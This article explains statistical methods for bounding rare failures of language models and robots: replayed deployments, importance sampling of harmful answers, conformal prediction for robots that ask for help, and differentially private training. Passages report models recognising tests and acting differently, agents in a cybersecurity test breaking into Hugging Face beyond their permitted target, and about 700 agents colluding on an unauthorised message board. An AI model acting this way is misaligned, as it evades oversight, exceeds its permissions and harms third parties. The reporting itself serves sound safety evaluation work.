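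The threshold is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, because someone or something has to notice them. After the release of GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations. It assumed that the audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A kind that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the chance of missing any of ten such kinds is at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, which under these assumptions rules out any new kind with a rate above

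> 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%.

This is about seven times the limit the rule of three gives for a failure that testers always recognise. There is little evidence for the assumption about the audit. The researchers know of only one new kind of misbehaviour in the whole period, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and they showed in hindsight that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it.

The team also extended the method to agents that edit files and call other software. These agents can't safely repeat their old actions on live systems, so the team had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees. A judge saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the original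 session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. The judge was built on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still detect a difference.

Outsiders can't access ChatGPT's records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to distinguish only roughly between common and rare failures.

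### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Deployment simulation draws one reply per conversation, so it can't distinguish a question that always gets a bad answer from a thousand questions that each get one occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests from a public test collection, none of which used tricks to get around the model's training.

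Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the test requests when it always picked the most probable next piece of text. When it instead picked at random in the usual way and was given each request 10,000 times, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

The 74% is easy to misread. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a person who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but 10,000 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The danger is that someone who automates the request will eventually get a harmful answer, as will a few people if millions ask.

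Measuring such probabilities by brute force took more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, the method that makes rare crashes common in a car simulator and then corrects for it. They sample answers x₁, …, x_k from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and compute

> estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered one does. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful and it gives each of them 5,000 times as often as the original does. Each then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is one in 10,000.

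For a language model, a researcher can calculate p and q exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces of text, whereas p in the car simulator had to be measured on the road. The calculation requires the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely publish for their best models.

The team made the altered model by taking the average difference between the original's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and adding a multiple of it while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more likely. If the multiple is too large, the model produces answers that the original would almost never give, and these contribute almost nothing to the estimate. So the team blended the altered model with the original and switched back to the original after the first few words. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

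The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating a probability of around one in 10,000 took 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain a harmful one just 5% of the time.

The formula is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many runs, but the estimate from a single run can be badly wrong. If the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model almost never gives, most runs will contain no such answers and their estimates will be too low. The rare run that does contain one will give an estimate far too high.

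Turning the estimate into an upper bound adds a large margin. Suppose half of all answers come from the original model and half from the altered one. Then p/q can never exceed 2, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to numbers between 0 and 2. With 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, it adds 7.7 percentage points to the estimate, which is far too large to be useful for a probability of 0.01%. Sharper inequalities would reduce the margin, but the bound would still be much less precise than the estimates appear to be.

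Several other methods appeared in 2026. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, learned which variants of a school mathematics problem cause errors and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues use the model unaltered. They start many answers at once and regularly copy the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful, dividing each one's probability among its copies. On requests for disinformation, their estimate for Llama was off by 13.9%, compared with 30.9% for Angell and colleagues' method, though each figure comes from only five runs.

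*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives an extremely long, costly answer, and its method only requires the ability to send prompts. As few as 200 runs were enough, including for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts come from a random-number procedure, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but are not failure rates for real users.

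In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared estimation methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often gave estimates of exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may well prefer the method that overestimates.

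### Forecasting the worst question

A precise probability for one question is of limited use because people word the same question differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 of the requests. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer therefore needs to know the highest probability of a harmful answer among all the questions that users will send.

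Let F(τ) be the share of questions whose risk is at most τ. If users send n questions independently, then

> P(at least one question has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

If one question in 10,000 has a risk above 10%, a random sample of 10,000 questions has a 63% chance of including at least one such question. But a tester who has tried only a few hundred questions has probably seen none, so they can't estimate F(τ) directly from the data.

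Analysts can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the worst questions seen so far. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of a few known patterns, so an analyst can fit a curve to the risks of those questions and extend it. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the size of a flood worse than any on record. If the worst of 100 questions has a risk of one in a million, the worst of 1,000 a risk of one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 a risk of one in 10,000, then extending the pattern gives a risk of one in 1,000 for the worst of 100,000. The pattern must break at some point because no risk can exceed 100%, but the analyst can't tell from the data where that will happen.

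Erik Jones and colleagues introduced this kind of forecast for language models in 2025. Sampling enough answers to measure each question's risk would have taken too much computation, so they used the probability of one particular harmful text, which they had written, as a stand-in. This leaves out the many other ways a model can word the same harmful content. Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates.

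They then split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to forecast the worst risks among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because rewordings of the same request ended up in both parts and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first. A company that tests thousands of questions and then receives billions has to extrapolate much further, possibly to topics it never tested.

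### A lower bound that is certain

All these methods give estimates. Nazeri and colleagues instead proved a lower bound, which is less useful than an upper bound. In one experiment, they gave Llama 3.2 3B, another small model from Meta, a single dangerous request and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed words. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, so the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to about 5%. With their own method, they proved that this probability is at least 0.00004%, or about four in ten million.

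The method treats everything the model could write as a tree. Each branch adds one piece of text and has a known probability, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If a first word has a probability of 1% and a forbidden word follows it with a probability of 2%, that path adds 0.02% to the total probability of harmful output. Every continuation of the path also contains the forbidden word, so the search can count them all as harmful without exploring them.

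The tree is too large to search completely, but each harmful path found adds to the total, and any missed paths could only increase it. The total is therefore a lower bound throughout the search and needs no confidence level. The method decides where to search using a measure of harmful internal activity much like the one Angell and colleagues use for their altered model. If the measure is poor, the search wastes time and the bound is weaker, but it is still valid.

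The comparison with sampling is somewhat unfair, because each method was allowed to generate only 1,000 pieces of text. That was enough for about 70 sampled answers, which is why the upper limit was 5%. More clean answers would have reduced the upper limit but left the lower limit at zero. If the true probability is close to the proven minimum, a sampler would need more than two million answers on average to see one failure.

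A sound lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a company says that its model never names any of those words in reply to that request, the proof refutes this and includes the offending answers. It also refutes a claim that the failure probability is at most one in 100 million.

A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer cannot confirm that a model is safe. A lower bound of four in ten million is compatible with a true probability of 3%, and a lower bound of zero may only mean that the search missed the harmful answers. An upper bound would require adding up the probabilities of harmless answers instead. To prove that at most 0.01% of answers are harmful, one would need to find complete harmless answers whose probabilities total 99.99%. This might just be possible for a short, stock refusal, but not for a page of advice in which every sentence could have been written in many ways.

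### When the judge is wrong

Each of these numbers depends on something that decides which answers count as failures. If a judge catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers, then at a true failure rate p

> flagged rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

A judge that wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers is excellent by most standards, but it is still too unreliable for very rare failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per 100,000 and the judge catches 80% of the failures. It will flag about 14 answers per 100,000, and about 10 of those will be false alarms.

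Checking the forecasts from deployment simulation can't reveal this problem, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate. Both would be 14, so the forecast would look perfect. Williams and colleagues reuse graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, and they acknowledge that their rates come from an imperfect procedure. For several kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also has to read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If future models write less readable reasoning or omit important steps, the measured rate could fall while the true rate stays the same.

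False alarms could also have inflated the 74% for Llama, but most of it is real unless Llama's refusals are much harder to judge than those of Olmo-3-7B, another model in the experiment. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. But this judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo, so it is unlikely to have wrongly flagged more than about two of Olmo's refusals in 100,000.

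### Error bars on benchmarks

The usual error bar for a benchmark score comes from the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which treats the n questions as independent. Kim and colleagues found that questions can be far from independent. They changed the names and numbers in templates of school mathematics problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. In three examples, one for each model they tested, between 81% and 86% of the errors involved a single value. On one problem, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

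Such clustering widens the error bar, as it raised the bound in the pharmacy example. Suppose a model fails 5% of 1,000 questions, and the questions come in groups of ten that it always passes or fails together. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 3.6% to 6.4%, but the correct interval is 0.7% to 9.3%.

When the questions in a group agree only partly, the tester can calculate the standard error from the data:

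> SE = (1/n) · √(Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations from the average score)²).

The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction make the result larger. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is about the same as with the usual formula.

Repeated answers to one question can also be correlated. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats them as independent trials but warns that conditions on the company's servers can affect many answers at once, which makes the calculated uncertainty too small. Real traffic also changes from week to week. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived, though OpenAI also adjusted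 the models' instructions during those weeks. An error bar based only on the number of conversations sampled doesn't account for these correlations or changes over time.

### Models that recognise tests

More questions and better error bars don't help if a model behaves differently when it is tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style wording. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployment transcripts as tests.

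A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge. But in 27% of cases in tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. According to the researchers' monitors, this sometimes influenced what it did. In the extreme case, a model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test would pass every test, and the tester's upper bound would be useless for predicting how often it misbehaves in real use. Replaying real conversations removes most of the signs, which may be the method's greatest advantage.

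A measured misbehavior rate of zero is hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 0%. The drop is far too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size. But readers can't tell whether Astra's true rate is 3% or 0.03% without knowing the number of runs, which the announcement leaves out, and whether Astra could tell that it was in a test.

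OpenAI added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, six days after publishing it. The card now warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with the findings on test recognition and the limits of monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

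### Agents that fail together

The break-in also exposed a problem with adding up the risks of single agents. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

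Suppose tests of single agents gave an estimated 1% chance that an agent would join such an attack. If 1,200 agents decided independently, 12 would join on average, and more than 30 would almost never join. But the estimate could also be 1% because, in one run out of a hundred, something prompts all 1,200 agents to join. The average would still be 12. Tests of isolated agents cannot distinguish these two situations, and neither can deployment simulation as OpenAI has tested it, because it replays each session separately.

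Copies of one model are likely to react similarly to the same situation, and agents that can exchange messages can also persuade each other. Under the standard correction for related tests, even a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents reduces 1,200 runs to the equivalent of about ten independent ones.

To measure the risk of a joint failure, testers would have to run whole groups of agents and count each group as one test. If they ran ten groups of 1,200 agents each and saw no joint failure, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one in a given run would be 26%. Mistakenly counting the 12,000 agents as independent tests would give a limit of 0.025%.

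## Robots that ask for help when their predictions are uncertain

Tests measure how often a system fails, and someone then has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. A developer can also choose an acceptable failure rate first and make the system ask a person for help often enough to meet it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) did this for robots that follow instructions in everyday language.

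The KnowNo system uses a language model to plan a robot's next step. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it assigns to each is its confidence in that option. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, a person picks one or stops the robot.

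Language models are often confident and wrong, so the developer can't just pick a high confidence level as the threshold. Ren and colleagues calculated the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed.

### From 999 examples to a threshold

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. This probability is the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure:

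1. Collect n examples that the model has not seen in training, and have a person mark the correct option in each. This is the calibration set.
2. For each example, compute the score of the correct option, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in it. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
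4. In a new case, compute the score of every option and keep those with a score of at most q.

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the rank is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so q is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option in which the model has at least 10% confidence. If the model has 55% confidence in the plastic bowl and 35% in the metal one, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If the confidences are 93% and 4%, it keeps only the plastic bowl and puts it in the microwave without asking.

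The proof requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new case's correct option is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 scores. The set contains that option exactly when its rank is at most 950, so

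> P(the set contains the correct option) = 950/1,000 = 95%.

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is meaningless.

If the rank in step 3 is larger than n, no score can serve as the threshold and the set has to include every option. A 95% target therefore needs at least 19 examples, and a failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999. As with the rule of three, guaranteeing a very small failure rate requires a huge amount of data.

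### How often KnowNo succeeded, and how often it asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen and on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. They used calibration sets of 400 examples. In the kitchen they also tried a simpler rule that adds options, from highest to lowest confidence, until their total confidence passes a fixed level. They tuned that level in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

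| Robot and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | none | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | never |
| Toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Toy food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | never |

The kitchen robot met its target for plans but not for completed tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can execute whatever it plans and that the text describing the scene is accurate.

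The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If 5% of the person's answers were wrong, the success rate of a robot that asks in 67% of tasks would fall by about three percentage points. People asked that often may also stop reading the questions carefully. Much of the asking was unnecessary. The kitchen robot's first choice was right 62% of the time, so it would have needed help with only 38% of tasks if it could tell when that choice was wrong.

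With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, KnowNo still reached 87% correct plans, but it had to ask in 86% of cases.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tried to address cases where a robot has a correct plan but fails to complete the task. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles both images and text then chooses among the descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If the conformal set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls, and the developers use the corrections for further training.

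After this training, with a target success rate of 85%, the robot put a cup in the right bin in 34 of 40 trials (85%). The exact 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 94%. On a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the success rate was slightly below the target. The guarantee now covers the robot's movements, but it assumes that the simulator's predictions and the descriptions are always correct. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the trials provide little evidence of how the robot would handle new wording.

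### The calibration set in hand

The 95% in the proof is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. In practice, an operator calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration set:

> coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α, rounded down.

For n = 999 and α = 0.05, the true coverage follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution. About 95% of calibration sets give a true coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%, and a little under half give less than 95%. With 80 examples and a target of 85%, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the corresponding range for the ordinary threshold is about 77% to 92%.

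A guarantee for one particular calibration set therefore needs a second percentage, the confidence level, like the pharmacy's bound from 10,000 tests. If the operator uses the 965th smallest score instead of the 950th, the coverage is at least 95% with 99% confidence. Ren and colleagues made this kind of adjustment. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, the operator has to aim for an average coverage of about 89%, so the robot asks for help somewhat more often.

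### Who gets the failures

Overall coverage of 95% can mean 99% for nine tenths of cases and 59% for the rest, since 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. In a kitchen, the tenth with 59% coverage might be the tasks that involve metal bowls or spoiled food, where a mistake does the most harm. Coverage of at least 95% for every possible input would prevent this, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that no method can achieve such coverage in general.

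A more modest fix is to calibrate each group of cases separately, so that each has its own threshold and guarantee. This takes more data. A group that makes up a tenth of 999 examples has only about 100, and its true coverage could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%. The robot also has to recognise which group a new case belongs to, and somebody has to define the groups in advance, so a group that nobody thought of gets no guarantee of its own.

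Changing the score can help without defining any groups. In *adaptive prediction sets*, the score is the model's total confidence in all options from the most likely down to the correct one. This tends to make coverage more even between easy and hard cases, but doesn't guarantee it for either. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, coverage still fell short on ambiguous instructions.

### Sets too large to be useful

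If a robot keeps every option in its set, the set always contains the correct one, but the robot has to ask for help at every step. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports this result for Gemma3-1B, a small language model from Google, which was used to plan missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key" in a simulated grid world with six possible actions at each step. The model was so confident in wrong actions that, at a 95% target, every set contained all six, so it satisfied the guarantee but asked for help 100% of the time.

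The only real cure is a model whose confidence is more informative. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on 4,000 missions with known solutions, and added a penalty for large sets to the usual training objective. The penalty applies when the correct action passes the threshold and a wrong one does too:

> penalty = max(0, confidence in the strongest wrong action − confidence needed to pass).

Because training changes the model's confidence, the program recalculates the threshold at regular intervals. After this training, the model asked for help in 9.7% of steps and completed 98.7% of missions correctly. Ordinary training on the same missions had already reduced the help rate to 12.7%, so the penalty accounted for only a small part of the improvement. A low rate per step can also mislead, since even the best version completed only half of the missions without asking for help.

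Better training may not be enough to make robots that rely on cameras recognise what they don't know. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested whether AI agents recognise questions about their surroundings that they can't answer. Larger models, better prompts and further training produced only superficial gains, because the models relied on the wording of the question instead of the visual input. Conformal prediction can compensate for this weakness only by keeping more options in the prediction set.

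*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal prediction to mark out the space that a nearby person's body could soon occupy. The median volume was 7.6 times smaller than under an industrial safety standard, which assumes that people may move in any direction at up to a fixed speed. A smaller volume lets the robot keep working closer to the person. The person's actual position was outside the predicted space in 0.016% of cases, but the test excluded recordings in which someone moved faster than the standard assumes.

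### Feedback and new surroundings

A robot's choice at one step affects what it sees at the next, so the steps of a task are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one example, scored by the worst score the correct action receives at any step. The robot applies the resulting threshold at every step. If a task's score is within the threshold, the robot's prediction set contains the correct action at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

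The robot has to be more cautious in tasks with several steps, because the threshold has to allow for the hardest step of each task. This helps explain why the robot that sorted toy food asked for help in 92% of tasks. Labelling is also slower. The team needed about four hours to label 400 tasks with several steps, compared with an hour and a half for single steps.

Each time Yuan and colleagues' robot learns from a person's corrections, its movements change and the old calibration set no longer represents them. The researchers therefore recalibrate after every update.

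Distribution shift also breaks exchangeability, and uneven coverage across groups makes the resulting loss of coverage worse. If the group with 59% coverage grows from a tenth of cases to half, overall coverage falls from 95% to 79%, even if nothing changes within either group. Separate thresholds for the two groups would prevent this particular loss.

Another repair is to weight each calibration example by how common such cases are in use relative to the calibration set, as in importance sampling, and choose the threshold from the weighted scores. In the example just given, each case from the smaller group would have a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.56, so a thousand examples would carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. The operator also has to know how common each kind of case is in use, and can't reweight a kind that never appears in the calibration set.

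Wang and colleagues tested their planner, without recalibrating it, in a different grid world with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It completed an average of 98.1% of 80 missions correctly over three runs. This is encouraging, but the new world was smaller and had the same four types of mission. With two failures in 80 missions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 8%, so the true rate could be above the 5% allowed.

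Developers also use conformal thresholds to set off an alarm when a robot's movements seem to be going wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates its alarm on successful runs, which limits how often a successful run triggers a false alarm but not how many failures the alarm misses. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that developers generally calibrate such alarms under the original conditions, and adds altered scenes to the training and calibration data. This can make the alarm more robust to the alterations the developers chose to include.

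### When some mistakes are worse than others

Coverage counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave and putting an apple core in the wrong bin as the same mistake. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from coverage to other losses. The developer assigns each outcome a loss between 0 and some maximum B, then chooses the smallest setting λ for which

> (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

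Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i, and a larger λ means larger sets. The extra B allows for the worst outcome in the new case. The expected loss in a new case is then at most α. If the loss is 1 when the set omits the correct option and 0 otherwise, then with 999 examples and α = 0.05, the sets may omit the correct option in at most 49 examples. They must include it in the other 950, so the threshold is again the 950th smallest score.

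Suppose instead that a metal bowl in the microwave has a loss of 1, a wrong bin has a loss of 0.1, and α is 0.01. The total loss on 999 examples can then be at most 9, which allows nine metal bowls or 90 wrong bins. The guarantee still applies only to the average loss, so the losses may all fall on the same few households.

The proof requires that enlarging the set never increases the loss. The original paper shows that without this condition, the expected loss can exceed its limit by almost any amount up to the maximum. Two papers from 2026 relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* instead requires the chosen setting to be stable when the data change slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* proves an approximate guarantee for calibration sets that are large compared with the number of settings the developer tries.

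### Filtering a language model's claims

The same mathematics can remove doubtful claims from a chatbot's answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises the method, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. Software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For every answer in the calibration set, it finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true. It then takes the cut-off at the usual conformal rank and removes claims that score below it from new answers. If new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that all the claims left in a new answer are true is at least 1 − α.

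*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this to questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, with targets of 90% and 95%. The experiment split 60 questions into calibration and test sets in 100 different ways. Repeating the split makes the results depend less on any one division, but 60 questions are still too few to distinguish reliably between 90% and 95%. Another language model usually decides which claims the documents support, so its mistakes can also invalidate the guarantee.

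A filter that deletes every claim meets any target, because an empty answer contains no false claims. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that researchers therefore judge these filters by how many claims they keep. For the pharmacy's chatbot, it also matters which claims the filter keeps. If it keeps "take two tablets" but deletes "wait six hours before taking more", the remaining answer is true, but the customer may still take an overdose.

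Deleting a claim can also leave later steps of an argument without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a fix that records which claims depend on which others and keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. The proof requires a correct record of these dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

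## Training a language model with a provable limit on what leaks

Most guarantees for language models so far hold on average over questions, or for one prompt at a time. A much stronger guarantee is possible against one kind of failure, in which a model reveals private text from its training data. Language models sometimes repeat such text word for word, including people's email addresses and phone numbers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any attacker can learn about a single piece of training data, however many questions they ask. Developers have to build this protection into training because they can't add it to a finished model.

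Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. Sinha and McKenna (2025) announced it that September, in *VaultGemma*, as the largest open model trained from scratch this way. No larger one appears to have followed. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) still used VaultGemma in November 2026 when they needed a privately trained model for *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Google has since also worked on private fine-tuning, which Sinha (2026) covered in a talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Private fine-tuning protects a company's own records but not the text used in the model's original training.

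### With or without one sequence

Suppose a developer could train a model either on a dataset D or on a dataset D′ that lacks one unit of D. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

> P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every set S of models that training could produce.

S might be the set of all models that would convince a certain attacker that the missing unit was in the training data. Because the inequality holds for every S, it holds for every attacker, including one with unlimited computing time and a copy of the model's parameters. So the guarantee is worst-case over datasets and attackers. Its probabilities come only from random choices during training, and it requires no assumptions about what users will ask.

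The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the model of the same name. The protected unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), very roughly 800 words. A sequence can be part of a long document or several short documents packed together.

To see what ε = 2 means, imagine an attacker who guesses whether particular sequences were in the training data. Preventing this modest attack also prevents worse ones, because somebody who could extract a sequence would know that it had been there. The definition implies

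> share of members correctly flagged ≤ e^ε · (share of outsiders wrongly flagged) + δ.

Since e² is 7.39, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of members.

With ε = 2, the guarantee allows an attacker to be right up to e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, of the time if half of the sequences shown to the attacker are members. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma's answers will be "statistically similar" to those of a model that never saw the sequence, but an answer can be up to 7.4 times as probable from one model as from the other. Real attackers probably do much worse than the limit, because it also covers an attacker who knows all the other training data.

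The δ allows for rare outcomes in which the ratio exceeds e^ε. On its own, the definition would permit a procedure that publishes each training sequence in full with probability δ. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so such a procedure would publish one or two of them on average. But with the Gaussian noise that Google used, when the ratio exceeds e^ε, it usually does so only slightly.

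### Clipping, noise and accounting

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (the change to the parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that example) and moves the parameters along the average. The private version, called DP-SGD, works like this:

1. Draw a batch at random, giving every sequence the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute each sequence's gradient separately. If it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to C.
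3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the parameters with the noisy sum, and add the step to a running account of the privacy loss.

Clipping limits how far one sequence can shift the summed gradient to a maximum of C, and added noise helps hide that shift. In VaultGemma's training, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 C in every direction. One sequence could therefore shift the sum by up to 1.6 standard deviations, which the noise alone hides rather poorly.

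Much of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random. Each batch had about 518,000 sequences, and a given sequence was used in only about four of the 100,000 steps. An attacker doesn't know which four. If the attacker did know, the same noise would give an ε of about 25.

The accounting in the last step is a calculation rather than a measurement. A program works out the distribution of the privacy loss for each training step, then combines the distributions. The privacy loss is the logarithm of how much more probable a result is with the sequence than without it. Adding up the worst case of every step would give a total too large to be useful. High and low losses partly cancel, so the noise needs to grow only with the square root of the number of steps to keep ε fixed, according to a formula in Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*.

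Private training needs very large batches. Across a billion parameters, VaultGemma's noise adds up to a vector about 19,000 times as long as the largest gradient contribution from any one sequence. Half a million sequences can outweigh it because their gradients point partly in the same direction, whereas the noise is random in direction. Gaponov and colleagues found that the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without, though their largest language model had only 30 million parameters.

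### What privacy costs in quality

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, trained without noise | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna say VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2, from 2019, is still clearly better at continuing a text. However, part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2's data and design, rather than from noise.

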